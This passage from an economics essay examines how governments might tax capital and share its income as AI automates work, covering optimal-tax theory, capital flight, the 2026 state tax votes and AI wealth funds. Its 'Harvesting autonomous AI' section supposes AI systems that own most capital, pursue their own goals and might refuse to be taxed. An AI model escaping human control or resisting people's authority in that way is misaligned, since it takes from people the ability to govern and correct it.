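Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, overturned the result using the original models. Judd's proof assumed that the economy settles into a steady state, but they showed that under the best policy it often doesn't. The outcome depends on how willing capitalists are to shift spending between years when returns change. If they are fairly unwilling, which most economists consider more realistic, news of a higher future tax makes them save more now to protect their later spending. The government can exploit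 this by promising taxes that keep rising, and the best rate ends up high. If capitalists are more willing, the best rate falls to zero, but this may take centuries.

On the borderline between these cases, the best policy is a constant yearly wealth tax equal to the rate at which people discount the future, which is 5 percent in the paper's example. This is a heavy tax, since even a 1 percent wealth tax takes a quarter of a 4 percent return. In simulations near the borderline, the tax approaches this level within 20 to 30 years, then drifts slowly up or down.

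The dispute about the very long run may have little practical importance. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both extreme answers come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity. *Optimal taxation and the Domar-Musgrave effect* (2023) points out that Straub and Werning's critique leaves several other zero-tax results intact. Theory gives no general reason to exempt capital from tax and no reliable rate at which to tax it.

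### While people still work

Albrecht argues that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as production needs them. Savers can escape the tax by saving less, which leaves others to bear it. A worldwide tax would stop them from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. Firms would then pay more for scarcer capital and have less left for wages. Albrecht adds that a tax shrinks capital more when machines easily replace people, so it would do more harm under the same conditions that make inequality explosive.

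For example, if the government taxes capital income at 20 percent and savers insist on the same after-tax return as before, the pre-tax return has to rise by a quarter. The table shows the long-run results, assuming that capital does not wear out and that workers receive all the revenue.

| Capital share before the tax | Elasticity of substitution | Capital stock | Wage | Workers' income, including the revenue |
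|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | −31% | −14% | −2% |
| 40% | 2 | −50% | −12% | −3% |
| 70% | 2 | −70% | −32% | −14% |

Albrecht is right that workers lose, but the main reason is a high capital share, which differs slightly from the reason he gives. Workers lose far more when that share is already high, and AI may be raising it. For a given capital share, easier substitution between capital and labor makes the wage fall a little less, although it also shrinks the tax revenue.

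These losses also take time to arrive. When the tax starts, the machines already exist, so the revenue raises workers' income by 13 percent in the first two cases and 47 percent in the third. The gain disappears as owners invest less. That might happen quickly with AI chips, which owners must replace every few years, and slowly with buildings. If full automation were only a few years away, it might arrive before the tax made workers poorer.

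Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) raise a different objection in *The AI Layoff Trap*, that taxing profits would not slow excessive automation. In their model, a company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every company in the sector. With their illustrative numbers, replacing a worker who earns $100 saves $70 and removes $35 of spending. If there are seven companies, the one that automates loses only $5 of that spending and the other six lose $30 between them. Each further job costs more to automate than the last, so a company keeps automating until the cost reaches $65, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at $35.

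A 30 percent tax on profits doesn't change this decision, because the plan that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. A tax of $30 on each automated job does change it, because each company then pays for the damage it does to the others.

The basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing in the sector, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing these assumptions doesn't remove the problem. The model also doesn't let owners respond to the profit tax by investing less, and Albrecht's argument depends on that response. Real corporate taxes lie somewhere between these two cases. A tax that leaves business decisions alone is attractive to a government that mainly wants revenue, but there is no reason to expect it to save jobs.

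Taxes on particular machines can help workers by changing relative wages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, study an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to support low earners, but it can observe only what people earn, so highly paid workers could cut their hours and collect the same support. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes cutting hours less attractive and lets the government give low earners more support.

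In the model from the working-paper version of *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, the best robot tax is small and temporary. It is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the one after that, and then zero. By that time, the routine workers who were too far into their careers to retrain have retired, and the government wants young people to have a reason to learn other skills. The best rate is also zero once robots do all the routine work, because there are no routine wages left for the tax to raise.

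Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI, which they assume competes more with cognitive workers than with manual ones. They recommend that the government subsidise AI at first, because it reduces cognitive workers' wage advantage. Once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machines. The paper gives no rates or dates, but governments can watch for that change in cognitive workers' job choices. Like the robot tax, this policy works only while people still earn wages.

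A tax on AI companies' profits may also raise too little at first to compensate displaced workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that when a monopoly produces AI, its early profits are too small to cover these workers' losses, so the government also has to tax workers whose skills become more valuable, such as the engineers who build AI. Later, the profits alone are large enough to cover the losses.

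### When the tax slows growth

After full automation, doubling the capital stock can double output, because a shortage of workers no longer limits production. Economists call this an AK economy, because output equals the capital stock K multiplied by a constant A. In today's economy, a fall in saving eventually leaves output lower but growing about as fast as before, whereas in an AK economy it permanently reduces the growth rate.

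Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year before tax, however much of it there is. Its owners discount the future by 2 percent a year and have logarithmic utility, which means they value a 1 percent rise in their spending equally whether they are rich or poor. Straub and Werning use the same kind of saver in their borderline case. Such owners spend about 2 percent of their wealth each year whatever the tax rate, and reinvest the rest. The capital stock therefore grows at this rate:

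growth = 20% × (1 − tax rate) − 2%

The economy grows by 15 percent a year with a 15 percent tax on capital income, and by 12 percent with a 30 percent tax. The table shows the yearly tax revenue per $100 of initial capital, with growth compounding continuously.

| Year | 15% tax | 30% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 | $6 |
| 10 | $13 | $20 |
| 23 | $95 | $95 |
| 50 | $5,424 | $2,421 |

The higher rate pays out more each year for about 23 years, which is how long a 3-point difference in growth takes to make up for a twofold difference in revenue (ln 2 ÷ 0.03). After that, the lower rate pays out more each year, and after about 30 years it has also paid out more in total.

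The example assumes that tax rates never change, recipients spend everything they receive, no capital leaves the country, and land and energy never run short. If returns fell as capital accumulated, the higher tax would eventually reduce output somewhat, but it would slow growth less than in the example. The owners' impatience matters less. If they reinvested everything, growth would be 17 percent under the lower tax and 14 percent under the higher one, and the payment from the lower tax would still overtake the other after 23 years.

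People who own nothing might prefer either rate, depending on how long they expect the payments to continue. If they have the same preferences as the owners and are certain of being paid forever, the best rate for them is their discount rate divided by the return, which is 2/20, or 10 percent. If they think there is also a 4 percent chance each year that the payments will stop for good, that 4 percent is added to their discount rate, and the best tax rate rises to 6/20, or 30 percent. People who expect to lose political influence therefore have good reason to want the money early, even though a lower rate would eventually pay them much more.

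### A progressive tax, and a tax on inheritances

Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would do more damage under full automation than it does today. They would impose it anyway, because they see essentially no other way to limit inequality.

A flat tax on investment income would not stop the gap between a thriftier family and another from widening. For the two families whose fortunes grew by 18 and 12 percent a year because one saved more, a 15 percent tax would lower the growth rates only to 15.3 and 10.2 percent. To make both fortunes grow by 12 percent, the government would have to take a third of the thriftier family's investment income and none of the other's. A tax rate that rises with wealth would bring the growth rates closer together, since the thriftier family eventually becomes the richer one.

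A progressive tax on spending would have much the same effect on incomes, because people save in order to spend later. But Trammell and Patel worry that the rich would put off spending until a government lowered the tax. A spending tax also doesn't change who owns the machines or holds the power that comes with them. Ownership matters, they argue, because otherwise the state might as well own all the capital and share the income equally.

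They especially favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a grant to every newborn. Such a tax should discourage saving less than a tax on the living, because people seem to care less about what their heirs will receive than about what they will spend themselves, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Merit has little to do with this reasoning, since hardly anyone would be earning an income by merit anyway.

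An inheritance tax also redistributes ownership directly, especially if the revenue pays for the small inheritances. A fortune that grows by 15 percent a year becomes 90 times larger in 30 years. If the government then took 90 percent, the heirs would still have nine times what their parents started with, but only a tenth of the share of the economy they would otherwise have held. However, the government can collect the tax only when people die, so it could wait a very long time if medicine greatly extended the lives of the rich.

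### Taxing consumption and rents first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose a different sequence, in which ordinary capital taxes play only a supporting role at first. They start from the premise that wage taxes will stop raising enough money. If working hours respond moderately to pay (an elasticity of 0.5), they calculate that a government could raise at most 46 percent of output from wage taxes when the capital share is 40 percent, and less than 10 percent when it is 90 percent.

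They would rely on consumption taxes instead. A 25 percent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as taking 20 percent of their wages and 20 percent of the wealth they already own, because either way their money buys a fifth less. It does not penalise saving, since the rate is the same whenever people spend. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes capital income could switch to taxing consumption and make at least some people better off without hurting anyone. If no one earned wages, an extremely high consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, would make everyone's consumption nearly equal without affecting growth.

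In a model with wages, *Optimal taxation and the Domar-Musgrave effect* finds large long-run gains from replacing most labour taxes with consumption taxes. But people would have to consume less while capital built up, which, according to the paper, might be too painful to justify the switch.

A consumption tax raises little at first when owners reinvest nearly everything. In the growth example, they spend only $2 a year for every $100 of capital. A tax that doubled the price of everything they bought would raise $1 from them in the first year, compared with $3 from the 15 percent capital tax. Because the economy would grow by 18 percent a year under this tax, the payments it funded would overtake those from the 30 percent capital tax after about 30 years and those from the 15 percent tax after about 37. Future generations would benefit greatly, but the tax would do little for people who had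 just lost their jobs.

Very high consumption taxes would also encourage smuggling, black markets and doing things at home instead of buying them. Korinek and Lockwood show that if such problems limit the consumption tax, the best policy in an economy without labour includes some tax on capital income. They therefore disagree with Trammell and Patel partly about how high a consumption tax can go in practice and partly about whether it matters who owns the capital.

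Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily. A rent is income beyond what someone needs to be paid to do something. Nobody has to be paid to create land, for example, so taxing its unimproved value does not reduce the supply. Radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and some unique datasets may be similar. Monopoly profits may be too, and they could be large if a few companies dominate AI.

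In practice it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for taking risks. An AI company's huge profits may look unnecessary after it has succeeded, but investors might not have funded it without a chance of earning them. Taxes on natural resources are also limited because, as Trammell and Patel note, nobody will want to own land if the tax on it exceeds what it can earn. Since natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, a tax on them can't raise much more than that until they become scarcer. Rent taxes can raise money without much harm to the economy, but they can replace a capital tax only if AI creates very large rents that governments can identify.

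Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid taxing robots and computing power at this stage, because such taxes discourage useful investment. They would instead tax the robot services and AI output that consumers buy.

### Harvesting autonomous AI

Korinek and Lockwood's plan changes when AI systems own most of the capital and use it for their own purposes. Consumption taxes then don't reach most of the economy, so governments have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Taking too much now slows the tree's growth, and taking too little means people go without needlessly.

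In the model, an AI system spends part of its resources on its own goals, the government takes a share of what is left, and the system reinvests the remainder. With logarithmic utility, the best share to take is:

tax rate = 1 − β

Here β is the weight people give to next year's consumption compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4 percent, regardless of the AI system's goals or productivity. The tax applies to the capital stock plus that year's income, so at a 20 percent return it equals roughly a quarter of the income. The best rate can be higher if people are less willing to postpone consumption, and it is about 11 percent in one of the paper's examples.

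Straub and Werning's borderline case leads to the same formula, although people own the capital in their model. In both models, those who receive the money own nothing and depend on someone else to keep the capital growing. Korinek and Lockwood accept that their later stage could also arise with human owners, if a few people had more than they could want to spend and reinvested nearly everything. Their advice would then be close to Trammell and Patel's, with a capital tax as the main source of income for everyone else.

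In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft, Weinzierl (2025) questions both stages. If people still control the AI systems, he thinks capital taxes will be easier to justify than the theory suggests. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits. In his view, these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that benefit may outweigh the investment they discourage. Slower growth would also matter less in a world of abundance.

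Weinzierl asks why AI systems that people don't control would let anyone tax them. This is a strong objection. The harvesting formula gives the best rate for a government that can still collect the tax, so it is useful only where people have kept control of the law and its enforcement. It would be safer to establish the tax before AI systems own much.

Weinzierl also doubts that sending everyone a basic income is the best use of the revenue. He would consider subsidising work that people find meaningful but that pays little or nothing. Such subsidies might help with the loss of purpose, but they would not restore workers' leverage.

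### Income without ownership

Even a tax that took all the income from capital would not change who owns it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, show that a capital tax paid out as a basic income can equalise incomes after full automation while ownership stays as concentrated as before. They suspect that the owners would hide their capital or lobby for payments that grew more slowly than their profits. The basic income would need to rise with the income from capital, or it would soon become trivial. They are even less optimistic about taxes on AI services, because they expect most income eventually to go to the owners of computers and robots rather than software.

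| Tax | Income for people who own little | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Flat capital tax | High soon after full automation, at the cost of growth; may lower wages before then | Small unless recipients save |
| Progressive capital tax | Similar, with more of the burden on the richest | Can stop the richest from pulling away |
| Tax on large inheritances | Irregular, and delayed if owners live longer | Strong if it funds small inheritances |
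| Consumption tax | Low at first if owners reinvest, very high later | Small |
| Tax on rents | Does little harm, but limited by the size of the rents | Small |
| Robot or AI tax | Modest, mostly through wages during the transition | Small |
| Harvesting tax | Possibly most of people's income, if they can collect it | AI systems keep most of the capital |

The flat capital tax could spread ownership much more widely if the recipients saved. In the growth example, suppose they invest half of each payment and then, like the original owners, spend 2 percent of their investments a year. The original owners' share of the capital then halves every 46 years under the 15 percent tax and every 23 years under the 30 percent tax. The extra saving also raises growth, to 16.5 percent under the lower tax and 15 percent under the higher one. But people who need the whole payment for food and rent can't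 save half of it, so the first payments would have to be well above the cost of living.

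## Whether a capital tax could be passed and collected

The revenue figures for a capital tax after full automation depend on a government being able to pass the tax and on no capital leaving the country. But owners could spend enough on politics to block the tax, or they could move their machines or themselves abroad.

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier to justify, because governments would no longer need to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work, and many people already see inherited capital income as less deserved than wages. But they expect capital flight to become a much bigger problem than it is today.

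### Why machines could move more easily

People care much more about where they live than about where their capital is, so a tax on capital drives investment abroad much faster than a tax on wages drives workers abroad. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax capital income more lightly than wages.

Investors usually move capital abroad by building new factories there rather than shipping existing ones, so capital moves only as fast as they reinvest. Suppose an investor has $100 of capital in each of two countries. One raises its tax on capital, and the investor starts reinvesting all returns in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5 percent annual return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At a 100 percent return, this would take less than a year. After a full year, the investor would have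 earned $200, so the low-tax country would have $300 of capital and the other would still have $100.

Equipment that wears out quickly speeds this up. If machines lose 5 to 10 percent of their value a year and nobody replaces them, half the value is gone after 7 to 14 years. AI processors lose 30 percent a year, so without replacement half their value is gone in about two years.

A lack of skilled workers currently keeps most industry out of small or poor tax havens. Robot factories could operate almost anywhere, at least until natural resources ran short. Trammell and Patel add that some capital might move to international waters or outer space, beyond any country's jurisdiction. That may be difficult, because ships sail under a national flag and a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it. Owners would still need a country willing to register their machines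 without taxing them.

Large countries can pressure tax havens today because a haven with few people has a small economy. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel worry that such pressure would stop working. If growth came from capital alone, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

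A haven could come to hold more capital than the rest of the world combined, but only if it kept attracting more than half of all new investment. Suppose a haven starts with 1 percent of the world's capital and the world's capital grows by 18 percent a year. In the extreme case where all new investment goes to the haven, it would overtake the rest of the world in about four years. If it attracted only a tenth of new investment, it would never hold more than about a tenth of the world's capital. Large countries would also have a strong reason to intervene before a haven outgrew the rest of the world.

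### When the owners leave

A government can tax the machines inside its borders, or it can tax its residents on everything they own worldwide. To escape the second kind of tax, an owner has to hide the wealth or leave the country, because moving a factory abroad doesn't change what they owe. Scandinavian wealth taxes are mostly of this second kind, and they provide some of the best evidence on how many people leave.

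*Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2025) uses Swedish and Danish administrative records to compare people exposed to changes in wealth taxes with people who weren't. After Sweden unexpectedly repealed its tax, wealthy people became 30 percent less likely to leave. Raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent in the long run. The effect is small because hardly any rich people move. In an earlier version of the study, Jakobsen, Kolsrud and colleagues put net migration at less than 0.01 percent a year.

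When an entrepreneur subject to the Swedish tax leaves the country, employment in their firms falls by 33 percent, mostly because some firms close. But other Swedish firms absorb 45 percent of the firms that close, and most employees lose little in the long run. The migration caused by a one-point tax rise therefore lowers total employment by only 0.02 percent and total investment by 0.07 percent.

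For each additional dollar the tax would raise if nobody changed their behavior, the government loses 22 cents because some rich people move away and 54 cents because those who stay respond in other ways, such as saving less, avoidance and evasion. If the two losses can simply be added, the government keeps about a quarter of the money.

Norway fared much worse. In November 2021, a new government announced that it would raise the top wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 percent and the tax on dividends from 31.64 to 35.2 percent. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight*, compared households worth more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million) with moderately wealthy ones whose average wealth tax barely changed. The share of the richest households leaving Norway in a year rose from 0.2 percent to more than 2 percent, while the comparison group hardly reacted. The richest households that left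 were about twice as wealthy as those that stayed.

In Blandhol's long-run model, the tax increase reduces Norway's wealth tax revenue by more than 80 percent, mostly because people leave. Her data end in 2022, so they can't show whether people kept leaving. If 2 percent left every year and nobody replaced them, 45 percent would be gone after 30 years. If 2022 was a one-year rush, the loss would be far smaller. Norway has not already lost 80 percent of this revenue, but the estimate is a good warning of what could happen if people keep leaving.

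Differences in the rules may explain part of the gap between the countries. Sweden's tax exempted private businesses in which the owner held more than 25 percent, so many entrepreneurs had less reason to leave. Sweden could also treat emigrants with strong economic ties to the country as residents for five years. Norwegians who moved to Switzerland stopped owing Norwegian tax immediately under a treaty between Norway and Switzerland.

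Owners would be much more tempted to leave after full automation. At a 20 percent return, a 30 percent tax on capital income would take 6 percent of an owner's wealth every year, several times the Scandinavian rates. Staying near friends and family would mean giving up a great deal of money.

### International agreements

In 2021, about 140 countries backed a minimum tax of 15 percent on large companies. If a multinational's subsidiary pays only 5 percent in a tax haven, the country where the parent company is based can collect the other 10. The haven therefore gains little by charging less than 15 percent, because another government can collect the difference.

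The exemptions are large, however. The rules apply only to groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. In January 2026, the participating countries also agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned elsewhere. Countries can still charge those groups a minimum tax on profits earned within their own borders, but a tax haven can choose not to, and so continue to attract the companies that own much of the world's AI.

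Another exemption lets companies exclude a return on their payroll and physical assets from the minimum tax. For physical assets, this return will eventually settle at 5 percent of their value. The exemption is meant to spare real factories while the tax still catches profits that exist only on paper in a haven. Under full automation, the real factories could be in the haven too. If a $100 robot factory there earned $20, the 15 percent minimum tax would apply to only $15, so its profits could be taxed at as little as 11.25 percent.

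A proposed minimum tax on individuals has made less progress. In a 2024 report for Brazil's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, the French economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires each pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax every year, with income tax counting towards that minimum. He estimated this would raise $200 to $250 billion a year. That November, the G20's leaders promised to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively, but did not adopt a minimum rate.

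A 2 percent annual wealth tax would not be enough after full automation. It takes half of a 4 percent return but only a tenth of a 20 percent return, so the largest fortunes would keep growing very fast. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make cooperation between governments easier by detecting cheats quickly and making threats to punish them credible. That might help governments that want an agreement, but it would do less to persuade a government that expects to get rich by staying out.

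### Taxes that are harder to escape

Governments can do a lot without a worldwide agreement. An exit tax charges people when they leave the country, which reduces what they gain by going. In Blandhol's model, a tax of 1 percent of a firm's market value when its owner emigrates keeps more of the productive entrepreneurs at home. With that exit tax in place, the wealth tax increase slightly raises national output instead of reducing it by 1.3 percent.

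The United States goes further and taxes its citizens wherever they live. To escape this, rich Americans have to give up their citizenship, and many then owe tax as if they had sold everything they own. Other countries could copy this system, but it would reach only people who were already citizens, and it would need foreign banks to report what those people own.

Taxing companies where they sell would stop them from avoiding tax by moving their machines. Suppose a company makes $100 of profit and 30 percent of its sales are in France. France could tax $30 of that profit whether the company's robots are in France or abroad. The company could avoid the tax only by giving up its French customers. This works best for countries with many rich customers. It would raise little in a poor country, or in one whose people had lost their wages and not yet received anything to replace them.

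| Basis of the tax | Can owners escape by moving machines? | Can they escape by moving themselves? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the machines are | Yes | No | New investment goes elsewhere |
| Where the owner lives | No, if banks report foreign wealth | Yes, unless there is an exit tax | Rich people may leave before the tax starts |
| The owner's citizenship | No, if banks report foreign wealth | Only by giving up citizenship | Few countries can enforce it alone |
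| Where the customers are | No | No | Raises little where people have little to spend |

Physical limits also make a capital tax easier to collect. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, with equipment from the Dutch company ASML. Data centres are large, use huge amounts of electricity and are hard to hide. The few countries that control the supply of chips could refuse to sell them to tax havens, or could tax the chips before they leave the factory. This is the best argument against the idea that machines could go anywhere, but it would no longer hold once a haven had robots that could build chip factories, because the haven could then expand without anyone's permission.

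### The votes of November 2026

California's Proposition 40 faced both obstacles. It would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of billionaires, excluding most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, with 90 percent of the money going to health care. To stop billionaires from avoiding the tax by moving away, it would have applied to those who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, ten months before the vote, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the official analysis for voters. According to GrowSF's *Proposition 40*, a voter guide from a San Francisco advocacy group, people whose wealth was hard to sell could have postponed payment by signing a contract that would still bind them after they left.

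Forecasts of the revenue varied widely. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Proposition 40 Could Raise Billions but Poses Serious Tradeoffs* counts about 250 billionaires with a combined $2 trillion, 5 percent of which is $100 billion. Joshua Rauh and colleagues at the Hoover Institution estimated only about $40 billion, because many billionaires had already left. People who expect such a tax can leave before the date that determines who owes it.

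The study also found that lost income tax would probably make the measure a net loss for the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax. A permanent loss of $1 billion a year would cancel out $40 billion only at a discount rate of 2.5 percent or less, so the study's finding of a net loss probably depends on larger or growing losses.

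Proposition 40 failed, with 52 percent voting against it. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. One committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, including large donations from Google co-founder Sergey Brin and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. That is less than 1 percent of even the $40 billion estimate, so the campaign made financial sense for the people facing the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the measure. In June, the health workers' union behind it had offered to cut the rate to 2 percent, but his office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed.

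The same committee backed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property. The measure led by 2.6 points, with an estimated 96 percent of votes counted, when the Associated Press called the result (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires provided most of the measure's $159 million in funding. Police and firefighters' unions promoted it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts, which Proposition 40 would mostly not have taxed.

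Proposition 42 was also a safeguard in case Proposition 40 passed. If both measures had passed and Proposition 42 had received more votes, it would have cancelled any conflicting part of Proposition 40, according to the California Attorney General's official summary, *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*. Proposition 42 also restricts retroactive taxes, so a future tax could not easily use an earlier residence date to tax people who had since left. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 42* (2026), the measure would make raising taxes somewhat harder. Only voters, not state lawmakers, can override the ban, and supporters of the billionaire tax have hinted at trying again in 2028.

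Taxes on high incomes did much better on the same day. California voters made higher tax rates on incomes above about $371,000 permanent. Washington voters kept a new 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, with 58.1 percent in favour on election night. OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026) notes that the state had rejected income and corporate taxes ten times in the past century. The tax still faces a lawsuit, and Washington's courts have held since 1933 that the state constitution doesn't allow income taxes.

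Colorado replaced its flat 4.4 percent income tax with rates from 3.7 to 8.4 percent. The change should raise about $2 billion a year, though most taxpayers will pay less. It won 51.4 percent of the vote in preliminary results, even though the governor and governor-elect, both Democrats, opposed it (Alvarez, 2026, *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul*). By contrast, *5 states vote for major changes to income tax* (Marsden, 2026) describes votes in North Carolina and Iowa to make future income tax increases harder.

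The results could mean that voters will tax the incomes of the rich but not their wealth, or that the side with more money wins. In Washington, the tax's defenders raised more than three times as much as its opponents. California's measure also had an unusual design, divided a popular governor's party, and targeted people who could move to Nevada without leaving the country. One vote isn't enough to tell which of these causes mattered. It does show that a wealth tax can win 48 percent of the vote despite overwhelming spending against it, and that owners can win protections that outlast a single election.

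An ordinary income tax collects nothing when an owner's shares rise by $1 billion and they sell none. Once the economy is automated, owners who reinvest nearly everything could own more and more of it while reporting little income. Washington and Colorado have shown that voters will tax rich people, but not that they will pass a tax that covers unsold assets, which would be needed most after wages disappear.

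### Whether to act before wages collapse

Before full automation, workers still have the leverage to demand a capital tax, and capital is less mobile than it is likely to be later. But this is also the period when the tax lowers wages, and it lowers them further if capital moves abroad. Blandhol notes the standard result that if capital can move freely and workers can't, workers bear the entire burden of a tax on capital.

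The harm to workers depends heavily on the tax rate. In the earlier example with a 40 percent capital share and an elasticity of 1, a 20 percent tax left workers about 2 percent worse off, even with the revenue. A 5 percent tax would leave them only about 0.1 percent worse off. A government could therefore start with a low rate with little loss to workers. This would give it time to learn to value private companies, find out who owns what and negotiate with other countries before it needed much revenue.

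The law could then raise the rate automatically as labour lost its value. For example, a government might take 5 percent of capital income while labour's share of income stayed above 50 percent, and add one percentage point for every point the share fell below that. If the share reached 20 percent, the rate would be 35 percent. Workers would use the leverage they have now to pass the law, and the heaviest taxes would come later, when there were fewer wages for them to harm.

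Owners would respond to such a law before the higher rates took effect. Some might leave early, as billionaires apparently did in California, so an exit tax would have to be in force from the start. Others would wait until workers had less power and then try to repeal the increases. Putting the schedule in a constitution would make repeal harder, but owners in California have already used the state constitution to rule out a tax. A state or country that waits for wages to fall may have to change its constitution before it can tax wealth at all.

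## Public ownership, dividends and other measures

A capital tax brings in money, but people who live on that money depend on whoever controls the payments. Any plan for replacing wages should therefore be judged by whether it gives people money, ownership, and a say in what AI companies do, and most plans offer only money.

### A public stake in the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on June 18, 2026. Companies that take in more than $200 million from AI would hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Covering hardware would matter under full automation, when most income may go to the owners of hardware.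 Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI business.

A commission of seven would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants them to block decisions that would harm the public, such as those that cause widespread job losses. The bill would therefore give citizens a say as well as money, but they would exercise that say only through the politicians they elect, and nobody would personally own a share.

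In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. But the median full-time worker earns a little over $60,000 a year, so the dividend would replace less than 2 percent of a typical wage.

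| Fund | Value | 5% a year, per American |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| Enough to pay $60,000 to each of 160 million workers | $192 trillion | $28,200 |
| Enough to pay $60,000 to everyone | $408 trillion | $60,000 |

To replace the median wage for about as many people as now have jobs, the fund would have to be 27 times as large, or $192 trillion. It could reach that size in about 24 years if its shares returned 20 percent a year and it paid out 5 percent. At a return of 7 percent, which is closer to what shares have earned in the past, it would take more than 160 years. The fund could support people only if AI made the economy grow very fast and people kept earning wages until the fund was large enough.

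Even the first $1,000 is uncertain. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Because other shareholders would receive dividends too, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to collect $350 billion. If they paid out 1 percent of their value, each American would get about $200. The bill only authorises the payments, so Congress would have to approve the money every year. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

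OpenAI has proposed a milder version, a Public Wealth Fund that, as The Decoder describes it, would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls such ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By July the company was discussing giving the American government 5 percent of its own stock, a stake that The Next Web (2026) valued at $42.6 billion. That is $125 for each American, and a 5 percent dividend on it would be about $6 a year. OpenAI hoped other companies would give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a deal would probably need an act of Congress, and some investors saw the idea as a publicity stunt.

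In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British member of Parliament Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would acquire stakes without a tax or a gift. It would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company. Electricity is one example. The energy regulator said in July that 315 more data-centre projects had applied for grid connections, and companies such as Microsoft have been offered dates as late as 2033. A company might give up a few percent of a project to get connected years sooner. The proposal is not government policy, and the state could bargain this way only while it controlled something the companies needed.

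### Shares in people's own names

Individual accounts would let people own shares directly. The United States already has a small scheme, Trump accounts, which gives $1,000 to each child born from 2025 to 2028 and generally locks the money up until the child turns 18. The deposit would then be worth about $3,400 at a return of 7 percent a year, or about $26,600 at 20 percent. The scheme gives nothing to someone who is forty when wages collapse. If Sanders's $7 trillion went into individual accounts instead of a single fund, every American of any age would start with about $20,600 in shares.

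Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's plans for different levels of unemployment, would open the accounts to more people and expand their investments beyond index funds, the only kind now allowed. Index funds leave out private companies and give savers little say in the companies they invest in, because fund managers usually cast the shareholder votes. A law could require managers to follow the account holders' voting instructions.

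Economists call the full-scale version universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues find that, of the measures they survey, only this one changes who owns capital rather than just who receives the income from it. Unlike a fixed basic income, the payments also rise automatically as the capital grows. One design they describe would require large firms to transfer shares to a public fund in proportion to their domestic sales, so that a firm would not reduce what it owed by moving abroad.

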